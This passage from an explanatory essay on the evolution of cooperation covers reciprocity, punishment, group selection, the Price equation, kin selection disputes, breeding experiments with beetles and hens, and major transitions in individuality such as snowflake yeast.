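Tit-for-tat works only between partners who meet repeatedly. In a large population, most encounters may be with strangers, but other people may have met those strangers before. Biologists call it indirect reciprocity when people help those who have helped someone else.

Suppose that everyone helps by default and refuses only a partner they know to be a defector, and that they know a partner's record with probability q. Someone who follows this rule among others who do so gets b − c per encounter. A defector pays nothing and receives help only from partners who don't know its record, so it gets (1 − q)b. The rule resists defectors when

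q > c/b,

a condition that Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, sets beside Hamilton's rule and the threshold for repeated play. With b = 3 and c = 1, people must know more than a third of the records. As with tit-for-tat, the condition protects an established practice but doesn't start one, because someone who follows the rule among defectors helps strangers and gets nothing back.

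Image scoring, which Nowak and Sigmund proposed in 1998, is the simplest way to keep such records. A person's score rises with each act of help and falls with each refusal, and people help those with good scores. But refusing a defector also lowers one's own score. Suppose the next partner looks only at one's last act. Refusing saves c but risks losing help worth b with probability q, an expected loss of qb. Reputation can deter defectors only if qb exceeds c, so whenever the system works, people lose more by refusing a defector than by helping one. People who help everybody then do better than those who discriminate, and gradually replace them. Once few people discriminate, defectors can spread.

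The remedy is for observers to consider why someone refused, so that refusing to help a partner with a bad reputation doesn't damage a person's own. This requires much more information, since observers must know the partner's record as well as the act, and they must agree on that record. If one observer thinks the partner was a defector and another doesn't, they will also disagree about the refusal, and then about how to treat the person who refused, so one mistake can spread through a network of judgements.

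### Choosing and expelling partners

People can also leave a bad partner, which creates assortment without kinship. Suppose two cooperators who meet stay together for ten rounds on average, and every other pair splits up after one. If half of those looking for a partner are cooperators, a cooperator spends 10/11 of its rounds with other cooperators, and a defector spends half its rounds with them. The difference, about 0.41, is r. With b = 3 and c = 1, rb − c is about 0.23, so cooperators do better than defectors.

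In this example, however, freedom to leave lets cooperators do better than defectors only when cooperators make up between about 6% and 61% of those searching for a partner. Below that range, cooperators seldom find each other. Above it, a defector whose partner has left soon finds another cooperator to exploit, so losing a partner does it little harm. Partner choice works better when searching takes time or when the next partner knows about the defector's bad reputation.

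Groups can increase what defectors lose by expelling them. If players know which round is the last, selfish players have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, showed that the threat of expulsion can sustain cooperation even then. The threat may not be credible, because the remaining members may also suffer when their group shrinks.

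### Why large groups need something else

In a pair, someone who stops cooperating in response to a defection hurts only the partner who defected. When a whole group shares the benefits, as with a drainage ditch or a common defence, stopping hurts everyone, including those who did their part. A reciprocator in a group must therefore decide how many defectors to tolerate. If reciprocators tolerate none, one defector or one accident ends cooperation for all. If each member fails to contribute by accident in 1% of rounds, a pair completes 98% of rounds without an accident, but a group of a hundred completes only 37%. If reciprocators tolerate a few defectors, those few do better than everyone else.

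Reciprocators also find it harder to get started in larger groups. Suppose that half the population are reciprocators who continue only if everyone contributes. In pairs, a reciprocator has an even chance of being matched with another. In a randomly formed group of ten, the chance that the other nine are all reciprocators is 1 in 512. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson analysed games of this kind in 1988 and concluded that reciprocity is likely to evolve only in quite small groups.

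Later work has partly qualified this conclusion. In *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, Takezawa replaced all-or-nothing reciprocators with ones that adjust their contributions to the other members' average, and reported that this one change altered the results significantly. Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, found that longer memories help cooperation evolve by adding ways to stabilise it, though the effect was strongest in small groups.

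### Punishment and the second free-rider problem

Punishment can target defectors without harming anyone else. If contributing lowers a member's payoff by c and the expected penalty for not contributing exceeds c, defecting leaves that member worse off than contributing, however large the group is. But punishing also lowers the punisher's payoff, and someone who contributes but leaves the punishing to others gets the same benefits without that loss. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishers as providing a public good that other cooperators can exploit. This is the second-order free-rider problem. If cooperators who never punish replace those who do, defectors can return.

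The second problem is milder than the first because it shrinks as fewer people defect. Contributing lowers a person's payoff by c in every round, but punishing lowers it only when there is someone to punish. In a group where nearly everyone contributes, punishers therefore do only slightly worse than other cooperators. Boyd, Herbert Gintis and colleagues built on this asymmetry in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003), where modest selection between groups is enough to offset the punishers' disadvantage.

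Punishers can also share the work. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010), Boyd, Gintis and Bowles modeled punishers who first signal their willingness to punish and act only if enough others signal too, so a lone punisher does not confront defectors without support. The researchers also assumed that the burden on each punisher shrinks as more take part.

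Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, attributed much of the problem to unrealistic models. Their simulations allowed punishers to act only some of the time, people to start contributing after a punishment, and individuals to belong to several overlapping groups. Punishment and cooperation then evolved through individual selection alone. But these remedies may fail if defectors can retaliate. In *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation*, Wolff allowed retaliation and found that, when mutations keep introducing new strategies, punishment can raise the level of cooperation but cannot stabilise full cooperation.

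### Punishment can stabilise any norm

In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992), Boyd and Richerson returned to large groups and considered what they called moralistic strategies, which cooperate, punish those who don't, and also punish those who fail to punish. The last part solves the second-order problem, because anyone who leaves the punishing to others becomes a target. If the penalties are large enough, a population of moralists can keep out both defectors and cooperators who don't punish. While everyone complies, nobody has to punish, so being ready to do so barely lowers a moralist's fitness.

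The words in brackets in the title describe the more troubling result. Suppose a group of ten has a norm requiring an act that costs each member 1, and each of the other nine fines a violator 0.5. A violator saves 1 and loses 4.5. The act's effect on the rest of the group doesn't change this comparison, because violators and compliers are equally affected by what others do. If everyone complies, each person ends up with 9 − 1 = 8 when the act gives every other member 1, and with −9 − 1 = −10 when it takes 1 from them. The fines are equally effective in both cases, since a single person who stops complying ends up 3.5 worse off.

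Scott Alexander's essay on Moloch describes an extreme example, an imaginary country where everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anybody who breaks a rule or fails to enforce one. All the citizens hate the arrangement, but none can safely abandon it. In *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, Gintis (2001) reached the general result in a different way. Using a model that combines genetic and cultural selection, he found that norms can be stable even when they lower the payoffs of both the individual and the group.

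The result weakens any argument that infers good outcomes from stable cooperation. Punishment extends cooperation to groups far too large for reciprocity, which supports the first premise of the optimistic reply, but it protects useless and cruel norms equally well. It can explain why a common norm lasts, but not why a society has that norm instead of a worse one. A society may arrive at its norm by chance, or powerful members may impose one that suits them. For beneficial norms to prevail regularly, something has to select among norms that are all stable within a group, and in the optimistic reply that is competition between groups.

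### Punishing the generous

Experiments show that some people punish cooperators as well as free-riders. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008) ran the same game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Students played in groups of four, and each received 20 tokens per round to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so each student earned most by keeping everything, but if all four contributed everything, each would earn 32 tokens instead of 20. Groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the punishment rounds, students saw what the others had contributed and could then anonymously pay one token to take three from another member.

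The punishment option had very different effects from place to place. The table shows average contributions out of 20 in seven of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Contributions dwindled almost everywhere without punishment. They stopped falling in all 16 cities with punishment, but at levels ranging from 29% to 90% of the tokens. Only 11 cities showed even a weakly significant rise in cooperation, whereas similar earlier experiments in the United States and western Europe had always found a rise.

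Students in most cities punished free-riders to a fairly similar degree. Cities differed much more in what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, the punishment of people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some cities students punished generous contributors as harshly as free-riders. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Low contributors had less reason to contribute more where doing so might also bring a fine.

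Revenge is one likely motive, since across the whole sample students who had lost tokens to punishers in one round punished high contributors more in the next. But punishers were anonymous, so students seeking revenge had to guess who had punished them. Lucas and Malki (2018), in *Revisiting the Antisocial Punishment Across Societies Experiment*, take that anonymity into account and interpret the data differently.

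Herrmann and colleagues also compared their results for each city with national surveys, and found that antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were readier to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Data from sixteen groups of students cannot establish whether weak norms and law lead to antisocial punishment, the reverse, or whether something else causes both. But the pattern counts against the idea that private punishment simply substitutes for courts and police where they work badly, because punishment helped cooperation most in places that already had strong civic norms and effective law.

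## Selection between groups

The optimistic reply relies on competition between groups to favour helpful norms over useless or cruel ones. Selection between groups has been debated for more than sixty years. Few biologists now deny that it can happen, but biologists still disagree about how often it outweighs selection within groups, and about whether it is just another way of describing kin selection.

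### The good of the species

In 1962 the British zoologist Vero Copner Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own numbers. He thought that birds gather in flocks and at display grounds partly to gauge how crowded they are, and that they breed less when food is likely to run short. On his account, populations that restrain themselves keep their food supply and outlast those that breed until they starve. In Scott Alexander's story of the island rats, by contrast, the rats that limit their litters lose out to the rest.

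Selection within a restrained population works against restraint. A bird that lays an extra egg leaves more young than its neighbours, and if the habit is heritable, it spreads. Restraint lasts only if greedy populations die out faster than greedy birds spread through restrained populations, but birds replace one another much faster than populations do.

The American biologist George Williams pressed this objection in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). David Sloan Wilson (2024), in *Response to Reviewers of Williams' Rule*, separates two claims in the book. The first is a rule of method, that a trait is an adaptation of a group only if selection between groups produced it. Speed helps a herd of deer escape wolves, but each deer is fast because wolves eat the slow ones, so the herd's speed is a by-product. The second is the empirical claim that selection between groups is nearly always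 too weak to matter. Williams concluded that "group-related adaptations do not, in fact, exist". Wilson, who led the later revival of group selection, accepts the rule but rejects the empirical claim.

John Maynard Smith had already modeled the case against group selection in 1964. In his model, mice settle in haystacks, breed there for several generations, then leave, mix and settle in new haystacks. He assumed that altruists die out in any haystack that also has selfish founders. A simplified version with two asexual founders per haystack shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose that an all-altruist haystack sends out 300 mice and every other haystack sends out 100, all of them selfish. If founders pair up at random, the altruists' share of the population grows only when it is already more than half. A rare altruist almost always shares its haystack with a selfish mouse, so it leaves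 no surviving descendants.

The assumption simplified the algebra but was harsher than necessary. In *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*, Wilson (2017) recalls that he revised the model in 1987 so that altruists declined in every mixed haystack but did not always disappear before the mice left. Altruism then evolved readily. In the two-founder version, suppose that a mixed haystack sends out 200 mice, 60 descended from the altruist and 140 from its selfish companion, while a haystack with two selfish founders sends out 100, or 50 per founder. The altruist leaves fewer descendants than its companion but more than the average selfish mouse elsewhere, so altruists increase even when they are rare.

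Modern group selection theory differs from Wynne-Edwards's version because it accounts for selection within groups as well as between them. The older reasoning persists in microbiology. According to *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, microbiologists often explain cooperation by saying that cooperative groups are fitter than selfish ones, which overlooks the advantage that cheats have within each group.

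### Two groups of ten

In the early 1970s the American theorist George Price supplied the equation that keeps the two effects apart. Suppose that a population consists of groups of equal size. Let p_k be the share of altruists in group k, W_k the average number of offspring per member of that group, and W̄ the average across the whole population. The change in the overall share of altruists, Δp, then satisfies

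W̄Δp = Cov(W_k, p_k) + E(W_kΔp_k).

The covariance is the between-group term, which is positive when groups with more altruists leave more offspring per member. The within-group term is the average change in the share of altruists inside each group, with more weight on groups that leave more offspring. Altruism makes this term negative.

In a hypothetical example, one group of ten has eight altruists and another has two. Everyone would have 2 offspring by default. Each altruist gives up 1 offspring and creates 5 units of benefit, which its whole group, including the altruist, shares equally. Each member therefore gains half a unit for every altruist in its group.

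| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists before | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Benefit to each member | 4 | 1 | – |
| Offspring per altruist | 5 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Offspring per selfish member | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Altruists after | 40 of 52 | 4 of 28 | 44 of 80 |

In both groups, altruists have one fewer offspring than their selfish neighbours, so their share drops from 80% to 77% in group A and from 20% to 14% in group B. Yet their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 55%, because most of them live in group A, which grows faster.

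The average number of offspring is 5.2 in group A, 2.8 in group B and 4 overall. Group A is 1.2 above the average in offspring and 0.3 above it in its share of altruists, and group B is below it by the same amounts, so the covariance is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. The share of altruists falls by 0.031 inside group A and by 0.057 inside group B. Multiplying each change by the group's average number of offspring gives −0.16 in both cases, so the within-group term is −0.16. The two terms add up to 0.20, which divided by the overall average of 4 gives the rise of 0.05.

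The between-group term can be positive even when groups have no effect on their members. Suppose that one herd of ten deer has eight fast runners and another herd of ten has two, and that a fast deer leaves three fawns and a slow one two, whichever herd it lives in. The faster herd leaves 2.8 fawns per head and the slower one 2.2, so the between-group covariance is 0.09, although no deer has helped or harmed another. For this reason, Martins and Nomura (2026) warn in *Beyond formal equivalence* against reading the equation's terms as causes.

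An alternative called contextual analysis handles the deer better. It estimates separately how an individual's own type and the make-up of its group affect its number of offspring. For the deer, being fast has an effect of +1 and the herd has no effect. For the altruists, their own type has an effect of −1, while moving from a group with no altruists to one made up entirely of them would add 5. The premise about competition between groups depends on the group's make-up having an effect.

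### Why the gain does not last

The altruists' gain comes from the difference between the groups, which selection within the groups gradually removes. Suppose the two groups never mix and keep growing, with the benefits always spread over everyone in the group. The overall share of altruists rises from 55% to about 60% and then 62%. By then nearly everyone is descended from group A, so its faster growth can raise the overall share little further, while the altruists' share within it keeps falling. The overall share is back below half after seven generations and below 1% after eighteen.

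Mixing alone does not stop the altruists' decline. If all 80 offspring leave and new groups of ten form at random from a large population with the same 55% of altruists, the altruists' share falls to 52% in the next generation. Random groups differ by chance, but too little to prevent this. As on Taylor's patches, altruism in groups of ten spreads only if the altruist's own tenth of the benefit exceeds the cost, which would require a benefit above 10.

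If the new groups are as unequal as the original two, the share rises from 55% to about 60%, and it keeps rising as long as each generation forms similarly unequal groups. This can happen when relatives start groups together or when individuals leave groups with too many defectors. Wilson cites models from 2004 in which such departures increase the differences between groups, whereas random migration would erase them.

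Help needs much less sorting when the helper gives up little. If the altruist in the example gave up 0.4 instead of 1, it would get back 0.5 in a random group of ten, more than it gave up. Wilson counts collective decisions and some forms of reward and punishment as public goods of this kind. This would explain why fish schools and bird flocks make collective decisions although their members are not close relatives.

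### More members or more groups

In the two-group example, a group does well by contributing many individuals to the next generation. The groups do not have to reproduce, and the outcome of interest is the share of altruists. In 1988 the biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished this from a process in which groups do well by producing more groups, and the outcome of interest is the share of each type of group. The philosopher Samir Okasha developed the distinction in a 2006 book. A group that grows to 52 members but never divides succeeds by the first standard and fails by the second, because it has produced no new groups. A group of 28 that splits in two succeeds by the second standard.

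Producing groups is more demanding, because Lewontin's conditions must hold for groups as well as for individuals. Groups have to vary, differ in how long they last or how often they divide, and pass their traits on to descendant groups. When they do this reliably and their members can hardly compete with one another, the groups start to resemble organisms.

Both kinds are common in the theoretical literature. Martins and Nomura reviewed 94 studies. Of those they could classify, 56 were mainly about which entities selection acts on: 25 modelled groups as settings for individuals, 25 modelled groups that persist or multiply, and six combined the two. Some theorists doubt that the two kinds are separate processes. Wilson considers the distinction secondary, and notes that all the core early models of group selection concerned the spread of altruistic individuals.

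The difference affects what evidence the optimistic reply needs. Evidence that cooperative groups contribute more members is enough to show that cooperators spread. Showing that groups acquire traits that serve them as groups usually requires evidence that groups multiply or die out and leave descendant groups that resemble them.

### One result, two accounts

The two-group example is also a case of Hamilton's rule. On average, an altruist lives in a group that is 68% altruistic, and a selfish individual in one that is 32% altruistic. The difference, 0.36, is the assortment r. The same number comes from dividing the variance between the groups, 0.09, by the total variance among individuals, 0.25. Each altruist creates a total benefit B of 5 at a cost of 1, so

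rB = 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 > 1,

and altruism spreads, as the Price equation also found.

This r counts the altruist among the recipients of its own help. Excluding the altruist lowers r to about 0.29, the benefit to 4.5 and the net cost to 0.5. The product of r and the benefit is then 1.3, which still exceeds the net cost by 0.8. Multiplying that difference by the total variance of 0.25 gives 0.20, the sum of Price's two terms.

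The Price equation and Hamilton's rule both give 0.20 and differ only in their subtotals, which are 0.36 − 0.16 for the Price equation and 0.45 − 0.25 for Hamilton's rule. The Price equation's between-group term is the benefits altruistic groups receive minus the costs they bear, whereas Hamilton's rule puts all the benefits in one term and all the costs in the other.

In 1975 Hamilton himself accepted that his theory of kin selection had never been an alternative to group selection. Wilson recounts that Hamilton worked through Price's equation and found that altruists lose to selfish relatives inside a family, just as they lose inside any other group. Altruism spreads among kin because families with more altruists contribute more to the next generation.

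In the table, altruists average 4.4 offspring and selfish individuals 3.6, even though altruists did worse in both groups. The altruists gained only through the difference between the groups. Someone who looked only at the averages might conclude that altruism benefits the altruist and that selection on individuals explains everything, a mistake that Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober call the averaging fallacy.

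Most theorists now accept some form of equivalence between the two accounts, but usually with conditions. Of the 68 studies in Martins and Nomura's review that discussed the question, 12 affirmed equivalence without substantial restriction and three rejected it. The other 53 said it depends on the case, or accepted that the mathematics matches but denied that the explanations do. These figures are a rough guide to opinion in the field, because one researcher coded all the studies and the search covered only papers with "model" or a related word in the title or keywords.

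### The quarrel over inclusive fitness

The argument became heated in 2010, when Nowak, Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson used *The evolution of eusociality* to attack inclusive fitness, Hamilton's way of adding up an individual's effects on its relatives. Wilson, an authority on ants, had long been one of the main supporters of Hamilton's theory. In eusocial species, some members give up most or all of their own reproduction to raise the young of others.

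Part of their case rested on which species are eusocial. The unusual genetics of ants, bees and wasps had seemed to explain why so many of them are eusocial, but biologists then found eusocial beetles, shrimps and mole rats without those genetics. Conversely, some 70,000 known species of parasitoid wasps and their relatives have the same genetics as ants, and none is eusocial. Clones are the closest relatives, yet only one major group of clonal animals, the gall-making aphids, has become eusocial. Nowak and colleagues concluded that the important factor is a nest that takes a lot of work to build, is close to food and can be defended. On this view, close relatedness within a colony results from eusociality, because colonies grow by keeping their offspring.

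They also argued that inclusive fitness calculations require weak selection, interactions in pairs, effects that add up and special kinds of population structure. The method gives the same answer as ordinary models of natural selection when these assumptions hold, and otherwise gives the wrong answer or none. They saw no reason to keep it when the ordinary models cover every case.

The next year, 137 biologists signed a reply. *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (Abbot, Abe and colleagues, 2011) argued that Hamilton's original work did not make all these assumptions and that later generalisations need none of them. The biologists thought their opponents had confused a general theory with the simplified models built from it. In the theory's defence, they cited its record on the balance of sons and daughters, where it has explained up to 96% of the variation between species and 66% within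 species, compared with an average of 5.4% for studies in ecology and evolution. The theory also explains the finding that eusociality has evolved only in lineages where females mated with one male, which keeps relatedness among their offspring high.

The reply is stronger on the evidence than on the generality of Hamilton's rule. The rule holds in every case if we treat b and c as statistical averages for the population at hand. But where effects do not simply add up, those averages change as altruists become more or less common, so values measured today may not predict the outcome later. The failure of many close relatives to become eusocial is only weak evidence against kin selection, because they may also need a defensible nest for b to be large enough.

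The two sides came closer on this point in 2015. Liao, Rong and Queller (2015) argued in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* that relatedness does matter in the 2010 model. Nowak and Allen (2015) responded in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality* that the critics had distorted the original argument. In *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) took Nowak and Allen to mean only that other factors decide which species become eusocial once relatedness is high and constant, which they called obvious from Hamilton's rule. The wider dispute continues in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, where Wild and West (2026) defend inclusive fitness theory against newer proposals to replace it in textbooks and argue that the suggested substitute gives right answers only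 when two errors cancel.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected to group selection in a 2012 essay, *The False Allure of Group Selection*. Genes make accurate copies of themselves, and selection favours those that leave more copies. He argued that when people say a society has succeeded, they usually mean that it became large, rich or powerful, not that it left many copies. He added that where helping the group also benefits the helper, selection on individuals is enough to explain it. David Sloan Wilson replies that much of the essay commits the averaging fallacy. That answers the point about helpers who benefit, at least where they benefit less than their neighbours do, but not the point about copying, which is a real difficulty for claims that groups multiply as groups. The two-group example avoids this difficulty because only individuals have to reproduce in it.

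Whether altruists spread in a given population depends heavily on whether groups differ, how new groups form and whether individuals compete mainly with their own neighbours. It does not depend on which account is used to describe the process. If everyone in a group follows its norm because violators are penalised, there is no change within the group, and the within-group term is zero. In the example, a wholly altruistic group has 6 offspring a head and a wholly selfish one has 2, so the altruists' share rises from 50% to 75% in a generation.

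Economists call competition between groups with different stable arrangements equilibrium selection. Wilson argues that Hamilton's rule describes this process poorly because the cost of an act depends on how many others comply. The optimistic reply to the fear that competition erodes values depends on this process. If growth depends on payoffs, groups whose stable norm benefits their members should outgrow groups with an equally stable but harmful one. Human culture can produce such sharp differences in norms even between groups that exchange members.

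### Many small groups or a few huge ones

The strength of selection between groups depends partly on how many groups there are and how large they can grow. In *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, Traulsen and Nowak (2006) modelled a population of m groups, each with at most n members. A cooperator lowers its own payoff by c and gives the other members of its group a benefit b to share. At each step, one individual reproduces, with a chance proportional to its payoff, and its offspring joins the same group. If the group then has more than n members, it usually loses a random member. Occasionally it splits in two instead, and another random group dies out, so the number of groups stays at m.

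A new cooperator has to succeed twice. It must first take over its own group, where defectors do better. If its type made no difference, its chance would be 1/n. When the game has only a small effect δ on fitness, and n and m are large, the chance is roughly

(1/n)(1 − δnc/2).

A group made up entirely of cooperators then grows and splits faster than the others, because its members each earn b − c more. Its chance of replacing all the other groups is roughly

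(1/m)(1 + δm(b − c)/2).

Selection favours cooperation if the product of the two is greater than 1/(nm), the chance for a mutation with no effect. That is true when m(b − c) > nc, or

b/c > 1 + n/m.

Large groups hurt cooperators because they take longer to take over a group from within, where defectors get higher payoffs. Having many groups helps cooperators because it prolongs the competition between groups, in which they have the advantage. With a hundred groups of ten, b only has to exceed 1.1 times c. With five groups of a thousand, the formula gives a threshold of 201 times c, which is too low because the formula is an approximation for many groups. The exact version has m − 2 in place of m and gives 334. If b = 3 and c = 1, the maximum group size has to be less than twice the number of groups.

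Migration raises the threshold for cooperation by λ/q, where λ is the chance that a new offspring moves to another group and q is the chance that a full group splits. If one offspring in a hundred moves and one full group in a thousand splits, b must be more than 11 times c, however small the groups are.

Nowak presented this process as distinct from kin selection, but Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) disputed that in *Group selection and kin selection*, deriving the same condition with Hamilton's methods. Splitting and migration are so rare in the model that every group becomes uniform before either happens, so relatedness within groups is 1 when the groups compete. The cancellation that Taylor found does not occur here, because a group that splits displaces a group drawn at random from the whole population.

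The condition is easy to meet partly because of how the model arranges competition. *The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that existing models of group selection let every group compete equally with every other. If new groups mostly displaced neighbours that had split from the same parent, cooperative groups would often replace other cooperative groups and lose some of their advantage. The formula also assumes that the number of groups stays fixed. Where successful groups absorb their rivals, the number of groups (m) falls and group size (n) rises, so each victory makes the condition harder to meet.

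### Beetles and hens

Laboratory experiments show that populations can respond quickly to selection between groups. In 1976 the American biologist Michael Wade reported a study of red flour beetles. He started each population with 16 adults, left it for 37 days and then counted the adults. Each treatment had 48 populations. In one treatment, he took as many sets of 16 adults as he could from the most crowded population to found the next round, then moved on to the next most crowded. In another, he began with the least crowded. In the control, every population founded one successor, so selection acted only within populations.

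The control populations shrank from over 200 adults to nearly 50 in nine rounds, which suggests that beetles that did well against their neighbours made their populations less productive. Wade's selection between populations still produced large differences within three or four rounds, and at times the selected populations differed from the controls by more than 200%. Changes in cannibalism accounted for part of these differences. Selection between groups could make populations smaller as readily as larger, because it favours whatever traits lead a group to leave descendants.

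William Muir, an animal breeder, applied the same approach to laying hens and published the results in 1996. Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death, and a breeder who picks the best individual layers may be picking the most aggressive birds. Muir housed each family of hens, all daughters of the same father, together in a cage and selected or rejected the whole family by its performance. Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the third, about as low as among unselected hens living alone. During the experiment, average survival in a year rose from 169 days to 348, and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237.

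Swenson, Wilson and Elias (2000) tried selection between groups on whole communities of species. Wilson describes how they put 6 grams of soil from one well-mixed source into pots of sterilised soil and grew the same stock of cress plants in each. They started each new round with soil from the pots with the heaviest plants, and in a separate line they used soil from the pots with the lightest. Plant weight responded to the selection, although the plants themselves could not evolve because the seeds always came from the same bank. The pots started almost identical, so small differences among the microbes must have grown into large ones.

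In all three experiments, however, the experimenter selected the groups. Wade chose which populations would found new ones and filled each new container from a single parent population, so the differences between populations carried over. Muir's cages held close relatives, so kin selection could also explain his results. The experiments show that groups can differ in heritable ways and that strong selection between groups can overcome selection within them. They don't show how often selection between groups in nature is as strict as a breeder's.

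Water striders, insects that live on the surface of ponds and streams, are closer to a natural case. Aggressive males mate more than docile males in any group that contains both, but they also harass the females. In experiments from 2009 that Wilson cites, females free to move gathered around docile males and avoided aggressive ones. Groups with docile males therefore had more females, and docile males persisted in the population even though they mated less than aggressive males within mixed groups.

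## How cooperating parts become a single organism

In the experiments on beetles, hens and soil, people chose which groups would leave descendants. At several points in the history of life, groups began to reproduce without a breeder, and competition among their members almost stopped. Biologists call such an event a transition in individuality, in which units that once reproduced independently become parts of a new unit that reproduces and undergoes selection as a whole. These transitions are the most impressive evidence for the optimistic reply's third premise, because every plant and animal results from one.

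### From genes to colonies

*The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, gives the standard list of cases in which separate units combined into a larger one. Genes that once copied themselves separately joined into chromosomes. Two microbes merged to form the eukaryotic cell, the complex kind found in animals, plants and fungi. Single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed. In each case, units that could once reproduce alone now reproduce only as parts of a whole.

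Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also counted changes in how information is stored and passed on as major transitions, so they included human society. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) reserves the term for cases that create a new unit of selection. Human societies differ and displace one another, but they do not produce offspring societies as a beehive produces new hives. Rainey compares their rise and fall to grey squirrels replacing red ones.

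Biologists distinguish two kinds of transition. In a fraternal transition, such as the origin of bodies, relatives join together, and a part can give up reproducing because its relatives pass on the genes they share. The main difficulty is how the group comes to reproduce as a unit. In an egalitarian transition, such as the origin of the eukaryotic cell, the partners are unrelated and both keep reproducing. Neither can rely on the other to pass on its genes, so the main difficulty is how both come to be inherited together.

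### What holds the parts together

Most animals begin life as one cell. If a body grew from ten unrelated cells instead, cooperation among them would spread only if the benefit exceeded ten times the loss to the cooperator, as in any random group of ten. When a body grows from one cell, any benefit greater than the loss is enough.

Starting from one cell also limits cheats that appear later. A mutant cell that stops cooperating can live off its neighbours for as long as the body lasts. But if the mutant gives rise to an egg, the next body consists entirely of its copies, with no cooperators to exploit.

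Early in development, many animals also set aside a germ line, the cells that produce eggs and sperm. The remaining cells cannot contribute to the next generation, so a mutant liver or skin cell gains no lasting advantage by multiplying faster.

Where parts can still reproduce, other parts may stop them. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers usually eat these eggs. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4. Her relatedness to another worker's son is half her relatedness to that worker, or about 0.16 when the queen has mated with eight males. She therefore gains by replacing her sisters' sons with the queen's. If the queen had mated only once, a worker's relatedness to her sisters' sons would be 3/8, and she would do better to leave the eggs alone. Multiple mating therefore gives workers more reason to police one another,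 even though it makes them less closely related.

Unrelated partners need a shared reproductive fate, meaning neither can leave descendants unless the other does. Genes on one chromosome have this because the cell copies the whole molecule at once. Mitochondria, which supply a complex cell with energy, descend from one of the two microbes that merged. They usually pass to offspring only through the mother. If both parents supplied them, a variant that multiplied quickly inside the cell could displace the other parent's mitochondria even if it produced less energy. Rainey expects the resulting conflict would harm the offspring.

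### When control fails

Cancer develops when these controls break down. A cell acquires mutations that let it keep dividing despite signals to stop, and its descendants compete with the surrounding cells for space and nutrients. Selection within the body favours the cells that grow fastest. Selection among organisms favours defences against cancer, but only to the extent that tumours reduce the number of offspring, so it acts only weakly against tumours that appear in old age.

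Biologists often describe this as a conflict between two levels of selection. Gardner (2024), in *Multilevel Selection and Cancer*, disagrees, because an ordinary tumour dies with its host. He divides the Price equation by class of cell and weights each class by its reproductive value, its expected long-run contribution to future generations. If body cells have a share ε of that value, the total effect of selection is

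(1 − ε) × (selection among germ cells) + ε × (selection among body cells).

A tumour can make the second bracket large, but ε is almost zero, so the tumour's growth has no noticeable effect on evolution.

The philosopher Samir Okasha calls this argument powerful but not decisive. He replies that most species also die out without leaving daughter species, yet nobody denies that selection occurred within them. He also argues that if early multicellular groups had to overcome cell lineages that multiplied at the group's expense, as the biologist Leo Buss proposed, there is good reason to regard cancer as a conflict between levels even though it is now an evolutionary dead end. Gardner and Okasha agree that it is a dead end in nearly every case. This is largely because the germ line prevents cells that do defect from founding lineages of their own.

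A few tumours have escaped this limit. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and marine bivalves whose cells pass from one animal to another. These cancers have outlived their original hosts by many generations, and they still mutate and undergo selection as independent parasites.

### New organisms in the laboratory

Biologists have watched the first stages of a fraternal transition. In *Experimental Evolution of Multicellularity* (2012), William Ratcliff and colleagues grew baker's yeast, which normally lives as single cells, in liquid. Each day they let the yeast settle and transferred only the fastest-sinking part to a fresh tube. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so the procedure favoured any mutant whose cells stayed together.

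The result was "snowflake yeast", which can evolve within a week. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, losing one gene, *ACE2*, is enough to produce it. New cells stay attached to their mother cells and form a branching cluster. As the cluster grows, the strain between cells increases until a branch snaps off and becomes a new cluster. Because of the branching pattern, each detached piece passes through a single-cell stage, so its cells are nearly always clones. The yeast needs no adaptation against cheats, since the shape of the cluster keeps different genotypes apart.

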